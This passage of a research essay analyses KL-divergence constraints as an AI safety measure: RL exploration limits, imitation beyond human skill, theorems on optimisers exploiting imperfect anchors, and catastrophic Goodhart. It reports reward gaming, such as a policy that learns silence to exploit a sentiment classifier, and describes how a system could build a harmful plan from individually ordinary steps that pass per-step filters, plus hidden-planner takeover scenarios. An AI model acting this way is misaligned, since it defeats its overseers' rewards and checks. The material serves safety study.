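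Falling behind at large k also doesn't necessarily make a model less useful. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, and training raises the success rate on one to 90 per cent and lowers it on the other to zero. The average score with one attempt rises from 5 to 45 per cent, while the score with 256 attempts falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent. Most users would prefer the trained model, but someone searching for a proof of an open problem, with a program to check each attempt, might prefer the base model.

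### Is the penalty to blame?

*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the usual penalty, KL(new policy || reference), confines the model to what its reference can already do and so caps its performance. It proposes reversing the order of the two terms, which barely penalises new behaviour. The argument is correct for answers to which the reference gives zero probability, but language models seldom give any answer a probability of exactly zero. In practice, the limit depends on what a model can produce in a realistic number of attempts, as Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*.

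A KL penalty can't have caused the narrowing in the table above, because Yue and colleagues had removed it to avoid constraining the model. The ideal policy under a KL penalty would not narrow. With a right-or-wrong reward, it would raise the chance of success on every problem that the anchor can sometimes solve, so it would score at least as well as the anchor at every k.

Yue and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed only the penalty. Adding a KL term with β at 0.001 barely changed the score with one attempt but greatly lowered the score with 128 attempts. This is odd, because a penalty for leaving the base model should help preserve its variety, and NVIDIA's experience was the opposite. The experiment tried only one value of β in one set-up, so it is weak evidence that the penalty does harm, and it gives no reason to think that a stronger penalty would do better.

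In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) found a clearer loss of capability on tasks whose answers a program can't check, such as long proofs. Their training method tended to shrink the chain of thought to almost nothing. Adding a KL penalty kept the chain of thought long, but the extra length didn't help, and the model performed worse.

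A KL term can also improve exploration with a different anchor. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary training gradually eliminates rare but useful words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. When an answer fails, training makes all the words in it less likely, including the useful ones. Their penalty protects rare words in failed answers, unless they are so improbable that they are probably noise. The anchor is a filtered copy of the current model, and the penalty uses KL(anchor || new policy), which becomes large if the model drops a word that the anchor keeps.

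With this penalty, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.2 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.7 points better than earlier methods. A larger model trained stably for 3,000 steps. The anchor moves with the model, so the penalty doesn't keep the model close to its base or to human behaviour. But the result shows that constraints called "KL penalties" have very different effects on skill.

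### Training cannot reinforce an answer it never sees

The more convincing explanation for the limits that Yue and colleagues found is that the model never samples the solutions it would need to learn. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show how this happens in GRPO. For each question, the algorithm samples a group of answers and gives each one an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

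$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r_i is the answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ_r is its standard deviation. In practice, the denominator also includes a tiny constant so that it is never zero. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, so training shifts probability towards the correct answer. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model through the reward.

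If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G answers is informative only if it contains both a success and a failure, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers at a time. With groups of that size, a question that the model solves 1 per cent of the time produces an informative group 15 per cent of the time. For a question solved 0.1 per cent of the time, the figure is 1.6 per cent. R1-Zero's training went through its questions about 1.6 times, which allowed roughly 26 attempts at each. If the success rate on a question had stayed at 0.1 per cent, the chance of sampling even one correct answer during training would have been only 2.5 per cent. R1-Zero could still improve on such questions because training on easier ones raises the success rate on harder ones.

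DAPO discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and keeps sampling questions until it has enough mixed groups. This makes training more efficient, but the model still learns nothing from the hardest questions. If these questions stay in the batch and training uses a KL penalty, that penalty is the only influence on the model's answers to them, and it pulls the model back towards its reference. The penalty and the lack of exploration can therefore reinforce each other, even though they are separate causes.

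If exploration is the bottleneck, helping a model sample better answers should raise its performance without any change to a KL term. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, tested this by adding a short hint, such as "Pythagorean theorem", to some training prompts. A small language model wrote the hints without solving the problems, and nobody checked them. The training objective had no KL penalty towards the base model.

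The model trained with hints and eight attempts per question averaged 48.9 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, with no hints at test time. Ordinary GRPO needed 32 attempts per question to reach 48.7 per cent, and its average fell to 45.1 per cent with 64. The hints contained no solutions, so the model could already carry out the methods but seldom tried them.

Another approach is to reward progress before the first success. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested rewards based on the probability that a model assigns to a known correct answer after its chain of thought, and rewards based on the logarithm of that probability. If a better chain of thought raises the probability from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰, the expected success rate is still practically zero, but the natural logarithm rises by 23. Models rewarded with the probability itself learned almost nothing on long answers, while the logarithm worked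 on both short and long ones. Both rewards require a known correct answer, so they can't be used to train a model towards a proof that nobody has written.

### Moving the limit with a teacher

Cai and colleagues went further and gave the models solutions to learn from. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem from five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to find the problems that each model rarely or never solved. A stronger teacher model then wrote worked solutions to a few of these problems. They briefly trained the model to imitate the solutions, then ran ordinary GRPO training on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times, with only 20 to 43 teacher solutions per round.

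This curriculum raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points over the base models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across all five models, the total number of problems left unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of those 538 problems but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

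The results of ordinary RLVR varied widely around the average. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 by 24.4 points but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH500 by 18.2 points. For Qwen3-8B, it also beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks. So ordinary RLVR sometimes does widen the range of problems a model can solve, but this depends heavily on the model.

The exact size of the gains is also doubtful. The base models solved at most 3.3 per cent of AIME problems on the first attempt, and Qwen3-8B solved none. Lee and colleagues measured 37 per cent on AIME 2024 for a smaller, instruction-tuned Qwen3 model before any further training. Cai and colleagues' test conditions may therefore have hidden abilities the base models already had, and some of the improvement may come from better formatting or shorter answers. Cai and colleagues' single-attempt scores are also inconsistent.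 For one model on MATH500, the main results give 63.9 per cent, but the appendix gives 46.1 per cent for one attempt and 63.9 per cent for two.

Even at face value, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning discovers new abilities by itself, since the teacher's solutions brought in outside information. Li and Liu distinguish capability elicitation, which makes behaviour within a model's practical reach more reliable, from capability creation, which extends that reach. By their definition, a long run of reinforcement learning may only elicit a capability, even though a few dozen good demonstrations can create one. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model however many attempts the two were given.

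Longer training may also extend the range of problems a model can solve without help from a teacher model. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning by Liu, Diao and others, as evidence that long and carefully controlled runs can do this. NVIDIA designed its reference resets for such runs. A long run gives a model time to learn from moderately hard problems, and it can then solve harder ones often enough to learn from them too. The experiments by Yue and colleagues lasted a few hundred steps, compared with more than 10,000 for R1-Zero, so they may have stopped too early to show this effect.

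### Human text is not a ceiling

Language models that began as predictors of human text have solved problems that no human had solved. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for doing so is unlikely to exist. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

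A model can therefore start from human writing and go well beyond what any human has written. Starting from human writing is different from staying close to it, though, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published what KL penalty, if any, it used to train the system behind these proofs. Such secrecy is common. DAPO noted in 2025 that OpenAI's o1 announcement and DeepSeek's R1 report both left out key training details. There is also no public estimate of how likely the base model was to write the proof, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how many nats of divergence it took.

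The KL penalties that developers disclose are far looser than those proposed for safety. Over a 10,000-token chain of thought, Cohen and colleagues' looser budget of 20 nats would allow an average divergence of only 0.002 nats per token from a fixed anchor. None of the experiments on reasoning models described here imposed a limit that tight, so they don't show how much mathematics a model could learn under one.

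## Can steps that each look human add up to a superhuman result?

Many small departures from human behaviour can add up to a superhuman result, because KL divergence accumulates from step to step. A policy's probability for a whole sequence is the product of its probabilities for each step, given the steps before it. The log ratio for the sequence is therefore a sum:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a_1,\dots,a_T)}{\pi_0(a_1,\dots,a_T)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid a_{<t})}{\pi_0(a_t\mid a_{<t})}$$

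By the chain rule, the total KL divergence of the new policy from the anchor is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the sequences that the new policy produces. An average of 0.01 nats per token over 10,000 tokens comes to 100 nats. That is enough for the new policy to always follow a plan that the anchor would follow only once in about 10⁴³ attempts.

Such a policy can look ordinary at every step. Suppose a task consists of 10,000 choices between a better and a worse option, and the anchor picks the better one half the time. A policy that picks it 57 per cent of the time diverges by about 0.01 nats per choice. Cohen and colleagues interpret the divergence as how much evidence an observer can expect to gain that the new policy, rather than the anchor, is choosing the actions. At this rate, an observer needs about 460 choices to reach odds of 100 to 1. Over the whole task,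 the policy picks the better option about 5,700 times, which the anchor would manage about once in 10⁴⁴ attempts.

### A limit per step or per lifetime

A developer can limit the divergence at each step or the total over the system's lifetime. Suppose that every step adds to a total score, and that the anchor's score on each step independently follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The square-root formula then gives these gains:

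| Steps | Total nats at 0.01 per step | Gain per step | Nats per step on a 20-nat lifetime budget | Gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.14s | 0.2 | 0.63s |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.14s | 0.002 | 0.063s |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.14s | 0.00002 | 0.0063s |

Under a per-step limit, the system can keep the same advantage over the anchor at every step, but its total divergence grows without limit as it runs. Under a fixed lifetime budget, the average improvement per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. An assistant that worked for years with a total budget of 20 nats would simply imitate humans except at a few chosen moments.

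The system could still play brilliantly in those few moments, since even 10 nats are enough for one move as rare as AlphaGo's move 37. A cap of 0.01 nats on every move would let a Go program play such a move only 0.4 per cent of the time. A per-step cap therefore prevents sudden leaps but lets small advantages build up, while a lifetime budget does the reverse.

Cohen and colleagues advise developers to count total divergence, partly because longer chats with the same total budget departed from the base model at least as much as shorter ones. Their formal limit covers the agent's whole remaining lifetime and assumes the worst case over everything it might observe.

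### Averaging away individual mistakes

An imitator can outperform its demonstrators without a reward signal if the demonstrators make different mistakes. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models to predict the next character in records of human chess games from Lichess. The models were not given the board or the rules. Each model learned only from games by players up to a certain rating, then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish.

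The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but only at a very low temperature, which concentrates the probability on the most likely moves. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature is necessary in their setting, where every expert is equally likely to have supplied any given answer. A model that simply imitates the experts reproduces their average, which cannot exceed the best of them. At low temperature, the model in effect picks the experts' most common choice. If 40 per cent of players find the right move and the rest scatter among six different blunders, the model plays the right move.

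The advantage comes from relatively few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by only 2.15 percentage points, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

The method stopped working at a modest skill level, as the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. Consistent with this, moves in common positions were less varied in the higher-rated data. The researchers add that their results are not evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not.

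Voting also uses a surprising amount of a KL budget, even though always playing the most popular move seems as human as a policy can be. If that move has a 40 per cent chance under the anchor, playing it every time uses 0.92 nats per move. Over 38 moves, the average game length in the experiment, the total is 35 nats, which exceeds both of the budgets that Cohen and colleagues tried (10 and 20 nats).

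When most people share a mistake, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than one person chosen at random. If 60 per cent of a large population hold the same wrong belief and the rest know the right answer, a vote among 101 people drawn at random is right only about 2 per cent of the time. A model can still do well if the people who know a subject write about it more than those who don't. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), using simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. Even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, a model trained on the writing of enough experts answered nearly every question correctly, as long as the experts wrote mostly about what they knew.

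This kind of improvement requires no divergence from the anchor. Suppose one person knows only law and another knows only chemistry, and each writes only about their own subject. A perfect imitator of their combined writing can answer questions on both, though neither person could answer both. A KL constraint towards the combined writing would therefore not reduce capability here.

### Faster thinkers or better ones?

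A developer could also run many copies of an imitator, or run it much faster than a person thinks. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it among copies of an imitator. Developers then train a new imitator on the team's answers and repeat the process. Carey, who analysed when quantilizers help, objects that schemes built on imitating human reasoning can basically produce only faster thinkers, not better ones.

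For problems with checkable answers, attempts that each look human can together produce a result that is superhuman by any practical standard. If a mathematician has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem in a year, a million faithful copies have a 63 per cent chance that at least one will solve it. Each copy still behaves like the mathematician, and selecting the successful proof adds at most 12.8 nats to the final answer's KL divergence from human behaviour.

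Without a checker, more copies may help much less. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 competition mathematics questions and took a vote over 16 responses to each. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the outcome, but running programs corrected more errors than it introduced at every level of agreement they tested. These models aren't pure imitators, but as Carey would predict, their copies tend to fail on the same questions.

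Division of labour is a harder test of Carey's objection. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that combined two facts known to different simulated experts, so no expert could answer them alone. A model with one billion parameters got 34 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing rules. When it could write down the intermediate fact, it got over 60 per cent right. An imitator can therefore answer questions that no single demonstrator could. But the experts could have answered these questions by talking to one another, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

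Carey's objection is therefore too strong if the comparison is with one person, but more plausible if it is with a well-organised group given unlimited time. Still, such groups invent new concepts, as mathematicians did when they developed linear algebra without anyone to copy it from. Whether fast copies of an imitator could do the same depends on whether the imitator can keep learning as people do.

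### Moving the anchor

A system could also surpass its human demonstrators if developers kept replacing the anchor with a better one. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposed feeding a model's own outputs back into its training data. The developer would ask only for the work of a "pretty good biologist", but the standard of work the model produced for that request would rise over time. NVIDIA's reference resets also move the anchor, but their purpose is to let training continue.

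Suppose a developer keeps the better half of a model's outputs, trains the next model to imitate them perfectly, and repeats this 20 times. Each model is only 0.69 nats from the one before, but the last is 13.9 nats from the original and is equivalent to a quantilizer that picks from the top millionth of human behaviour. Each round takes two samples per output kept, while quantilizing the original model directly would take a million samples per output. This largely answers Jermyn's complaint that quantilizing takes a lot of compute, but the limit on harm also rises about a millionfold.

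A model retrained to imitate selected outputs perfectly would only filter what the original could already do. In practice, the retrained model also generalises from those outputs, so it can produce work that the original would hardly ever have produced, for better or worse. Jermyn thought a gradual path was safer than asking directly for a superhuman model, but did not find it very comforting, because a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a "very dangerous misaligned model". Small steps therefore help only if someone can recognise a bad one and stop.

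Developers already move away from human demonstrations. Wei explains in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that imitation is useful until a model sometimes succeeds. After that, practitioners generally let the model learn only from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from people's.

### Can an imitator copy the process of learning?

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that imitating a person who learns, however well, would not produce a system that learns the same way. When people study a subject for months, their brains change. An imitator's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are fixed once training ends, so it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of changes using only its temporary activity and the text it can read. If the post is right, imitating a learner does not remove the need to move the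 anchor.

Suppose DeepMind had stopped training AlphaZero at a chess Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and had then trained a second network on records of AlphaZero at every stage up to that point. The second network could easily copy the 2500-rated player. But to reach 3500 with its weights fixed, it would have to work out for itself what AlphaZero would have learned from millions more games, because the records stop at 2500.

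One reply is that a language model can carry out a learning procedure in writing. It could list Go positions with estimates of their value, look a few moves ahead and write down better estimates. But if developers then train the model on those estimates, its weights change, and the improvement comes from the look-ahead search as well as from imitation.

The LessWrong post describes a second test, in which a model whose training data contains no trace of linear algebra gets textbooks on the subject and unlimited room for notes. Its author predicts that the model would fail to make progress beyond the textbooks. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and a model has only a fixed number of processing layers to make sense of the text before it writes each token. Notes don't help if the model can't understand them either.

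A commenter replied that good notes could express a new idea in terms the early layers can process quickly, and that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write such notes. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research requires learning anything as deep as linear algebra from scratch. Another commenter pointed to work by the company Sakana AI on networks that turn a document directly into changes to a model's weights. The author does not consider this the kind of continual learning at issue.

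The author also wrote in early 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. Even if a model did, that would not necessarily refute the claim about imitation, because today's leading models learn from rewards as well as human text. The AlphaZero argument is convincing for long learning processes that leave few written traces, but less so for research in which people record most of their intermediate steps.

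### A chess engine that plays only human moves

It seems feasible for a chess engine to beat everyone in a group while playing only moves that the group recognises as good. In each position, it could choose the best of three moves that people like. Jacob and colleagues' search came close to this when it easily beat Maia, a model that imitates human players, without becoming worse at matching people's moves. Such an engine would still be weaker than an unrestricted one, since it could never play a winning move that people would dismiss.

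If people play the three moves equally often, always choosing the best one adds 1.1 nats of KL divergence per move, or 44 nats over 40 moves. The group would make the same 40 choices about once in 10¹⁹ games. People might approve of every move and still not understand the game, because a move can look good to them for the wrong reason. The further ahead the engine calculates, the more often this could happen.

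In chess, this method only wins games, but elsewhere an AI system could use it to assemble a harmful plan from ordinary actions such as sending an email, renting a server or hiring a contractor. A plan of 40 steps, each of which a person would take with a one-in-three chance, has the same divergence as the chess game. A filter that blocked any action with less than a 10 per cent chance under the anchor would let every step through.

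The different constraints handle this plan very differently, assuming that it earns the highest reward:

| Constraint | How often the system could follow the plan |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer that picks from the top third at every step | Every time |
| Average lifetime budget of 20 nats | 47% of the time |
| Quantilizer over whole plans, with a divergence of 20 nats | At most once in 25 billion attempts |

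Only the last gives much protection, and it would prevent the brilliant chess game just as effectively.

Human actions also aren't independent, so some harmful plans require much less than 44 nats. If one person in a million is a con artist, behaving like one takes 13.8 nats at the start and very little afterwards, because con artists tend to continue their schemes. Cohen and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which a policy uses most of the KL "upfront" to switch behaviour and little to continue it.

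A safer version of the chess engine would choose moves by how people rate the position a few moves later, instead of by its own forecast of who will win. It would repeatedly find short sequences of moves that lead to positions people rate highly but would need luck to reach themselves. The engine should still beat the people whose judgement it uses, and no long-term goal of its own would guide its choices. But the method relies heavily on human evaluations, which a capable system might learn to influence.

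### Is pure imitation safe?

The danger in these plans comes from a search for high scores. Cohen and Hutter argue that without such a search, an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell apart from a human, and training pushes the system away from such poor imitation.

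Most of the arguments on the other side involve some part of the imitator pursuing its own goal. Cohen and Hutter answer six:

| How the imitator might become dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's answer |
|---|---|
| A part that directs attention seizes power to make better predictions | Its choices have only affected the computation around it, so a simpler model of their effects leaves out the outside world |
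| The imitator suspects that distant intelligent beings are generating its data, and copies the harmful "mistakes" they insert | A hypothesis without the beings explains the same data more simply |
| It learns to achieve goals optimally because that is simpler than achieving them as a human would | A capable imitator can distinguish human plans from optimal ones |
| It acts out a story about a superintelligence taking over | A human author's story does not contain a plan that would work |
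| To imitate human planning, it contains a planner that decides to take over | The planner only computes what a person would plan, and nothing carries out a plan of its own |
| A hidden planner behaves well in training and waits for a chance to act | In training it would only approve the output of an honest imitator, so training would replace it with something simpler |

They are least sure of part of the last answer, which they call "not a knockdown argument" because it depends on how the network is built, and parts that share weights complicate it. They still conclude that regulators can safely treat imitators differently from long-term planning agents.

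The core argument compares an imitator with one person, so it may not apply to large groups of imitators. A million copies working at a thousand times human speed do not, as a group, resemble any person, even if each copy does. Most copies would presumably refuse to help cause extinction, as most people would, but dividing the work could hide its purpose from each of them.

A stronger reply is that pure imitation is safe but would not be capable enough. If an imitator can't learn over months and years as a scientist does, developers will want to add a process that lets it. If that process rewards results, the system is no longer a pure imitator, and Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer covers it. For example, an agent trained to imitate Pac-Man players who spare the ghosts would soon stop sparing them if it then learned from the score.

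Defenders of imitation answer that the added process could have imitation as its only objective, so that the system learns new things only as a person would. This would preserve the safety argument and avoid much of the capability loss, but no one has shown how to build such a system.

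## How much safety does the constraint buy when the anchor is only a model of humans?

A KL constraint provides much less safety when the anchor is a model of humans than when it is the humans themselves, and it may provide very little in new situations. The safety argument depends on how far the system moves from the people being imitated, which nobody can measure directly. Developers can instead measure and limit how far it moves from the model.

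### A coin that never lands heads

Cohen and colleagues use coins to show the same gap as in the earlier example of chemists and a nerve agent. Heads represents a harmful action. The trusted human's coin always lands tails, while the imitator's lands heads once in 200 tosses. KL(human || imitator) is only 0.005 nats, but a new policy that copies the imitator has an infinite KL divergence from the human. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule for ordinary distances that means two towns close to a third must be fairly close to each other.

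Imitation training makes only KL(human || imitator) small, which is an average over only what humans do. More data lowers the probability that the imitator gives to heads, but slowly. If the imitator starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely and then sees n tails in a row, it gives heads a probability of 1/(n + 2). After a million tails, an optimiser needs 13.8 nats to make heads certain. The imitator must see about 485 million tails before making heads certain would exceed a 20-nat budget.

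In this example the imitator can at least learn from repeated flips of the same coin. It has no such evidence in a situation that no demonstrator has met.

### Why more data barely helps

Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap remains in new situations even if the imitator has seen an enormous amount of human behaviour. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler explanations count for more. Programs gain weight when they predict the demonstrators' actions well, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

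The proof constructs a rival for each program. Pick an event E that has never happened before, such as the first email from a particular address. Until that event, the rival behaves exactly like the original program. Afterwards, it pursues the optimiser's goal almost as well as possible. This takes some extra code, whose length in bits is at most

$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\pi_0)+d$$

K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes the goal, and K(E) is the length of the shortest one that recognises the event. The third term covers a number that sets the rival's target score v, which depends on the probability π₀ the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code that searches for a plan.

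Since the rival is at most Δ bits longer, its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The two programs have made identical predictions up to now, so the demonstrations have not changed that ratio. The same is true of every program in the mixture, so when E happens, the imitator gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. KL divergence is an average log ratio, so the near-optimal policy is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, from the imitator.

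The amount of training data does not appear in this bound. An event stops being new once it has happened, so more data only leaves fewer simple events still to come. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in the last month of someone's life with the simplest one in their second month. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that rises without limit. For example, a system that has run for 700,000 steps has yet to reach step 1,000,000, which is very easy to describe. The optimiser can imitate humans until such a moment, using none of its KL budget, and then use all of it.

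An optimiser that finds the best policy within its KL budget will score at least as well as the policy in the proof. If only unsafe strategies can keep the reward near its maximum, as Cohen and colleagues fear, the optimiser will be unsafe even if no human would behave that way. Constraining total variation distance instead would be worse, because only reward-maximising actions would gain probability, even if the anchor copied the human perfectly.

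The assumptions are highly idealised. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a real neural network does not consider every possible program. The theorem also assumes an optimiser capable enough to find the near-optimal plan. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formally models very careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a reason to worry about real systems as they become more careful and open-minded.

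The bound may also be too loose to show that a small budget is unsafe. Twenty nats is about 29 bits, less than four characters at 8 bits each, and code for a search and a goal is unlikely to be that short. If the extra code took 50 characters, the bound would be 277 nats, and the theorem would leave open whether a lifetime budget of 20 nats is safe. A limit of 0.01 nats per token, however, would let the total reach 277 nats after 27,700 tokens. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against per-token limits than against a small lifetime budget.

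### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether an optimiser exploits a real language model in a similar way. They had Mixtral, an open base model, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and the policy wrote the teacher's. A small classifier rated the sentiment of the student's replies from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and this rating was the reward. Mixtral was also the anchor, and each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

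The policy had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. At every token, the network set the fraction of the remaining budget to use, and a mixing step kept the policy's divergence from Mixtral within that amount. The team raised the budget gradually from zero over the first half of training. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its policy earned much less reward than the others.

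With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it still used nearly all of that budget to move towards silence, with moderate success.

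Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because after several empty replies Mixtral itself predicts more of them. When Cohen and colleagues retrained the policies on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budget, the average divergence per token halved. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts and judged which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable:

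| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat policy | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat policy | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

A KL limit of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that its anchor does only once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the model of humans. But their doubt is a guess about the training data, which the experiment did not measure. A perfect model of humans would have allowed the same behaviour if people fell silent often enough, so the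 poor reward may explain the result as much as the imperfect anchor does.

The experiment does not test the theorem's claim that near-optimal strategies are simple, since silence is simple regardless of how well it scores. It also included no superhuman skill to gain, no catastrophe to prevent and no KL budget below 10 nats. It does show that a KL limit that is tight by industry standards can leave a system worse than its anchor when the reward is wrong.

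### When the errors have heavy tails

Cohen and colleagues' theorem is about errors in the anchor, but heavy-tailed errors in the reward can make a KL constraint fail even with a perfect anchor. Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Their proof raises the chance of scoring above some high threshold t to c/t. These scores add at least c to the average reward, however high the threshold is. If P(t) is the anchor's chance of scoring above t, the divergence is roughly

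$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(t)}$$

On a bell curve, the logarithm grows with the square of the threshold t, so the divergence rises with t. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the divergence approaches a constant. With any heavier tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero.

This proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Under a fixed penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both keep growing, and the true value might then grow too. They are more worried about a cap on total divergence, or a penalty that developers keep adjusting to hold divergence at a target. Once divergence reaches that limit, the optimiser can raise the proxy reward only by making its rare exploits more extreme. To stay within the limit, it has to exploit the reward less often or let its ordinary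 answers get worse. When the reward is already high, worse ordinary answers lower the proxy reward much less than exploiting it less often would.

This failure cannot occur when the reward has a fixed range, as with a checker that gives 0 or 1. But limiting the range can introduce a different error. A stock-trading system with capped rewards, for example, would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

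A KL penalty works much better if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value has no upper bound, it then rises without limit as the penalty weakens. For example, suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Optimizing the proxy under a KL constraint then never lowers the true value. With a budget of 8 nats, the best policy for the proxy raises the true value by 2.8σ, compared with 4σ for a perfect reward.

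### Why real reward rises and then falls

In practice, optimising a learned reward does eventually make systems worse. The standard demonstration is the 2022 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who built a "real" reward function and a simpler proxy that closely agreed with it on the base model's usual output. As they optimised for the proxy, the real reward rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in real reward was roughly

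$$a\,d-b\,d^2,\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at twice that value. Since d is the square root of the divergence, four times the KL that gives the best result is enough to lose the whole improvement.

Kwa and colleagues offer a partial explanation of that fall. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, and light-tailed errors independent of the true value would not cause a fall, so they conclude that the errors are probably not independent. Text that earns an undeserved high score tends to have features that people dislike.

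Selecting on a proxy can fail when its errors depend on the true value, even if the errors are light-tailed and average out to zero. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have exact scores. Of the outputs with proxy scores above 6, fewer than one in a million have a true value above 6. The rest have true values between −1 and 1 and large errors, so selecting harder on the proxy hardly ever finds a true value above 1.

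Cohen and colleagues explain the fall differently, arguing that an optimiser tends to amplify simple behaviours that the imitator has not ruled out, such as the teacher's silence. The two explanations are compatible, since a reward model can score a simple pattern like silence too highly. Both imply that the safe amount of divergence depends on the reward and the anchor, so a developer cannot assume that a budget that is safe for one system is safe for another.

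### A limit on size, not direction

Checkers for mathematics and code are much less vague than a learned reward, but they also make mistakes. A program can pass every available test and still fail on inputs the tests leave out. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study what happens when a checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They call the accepted wrong answers hacks.

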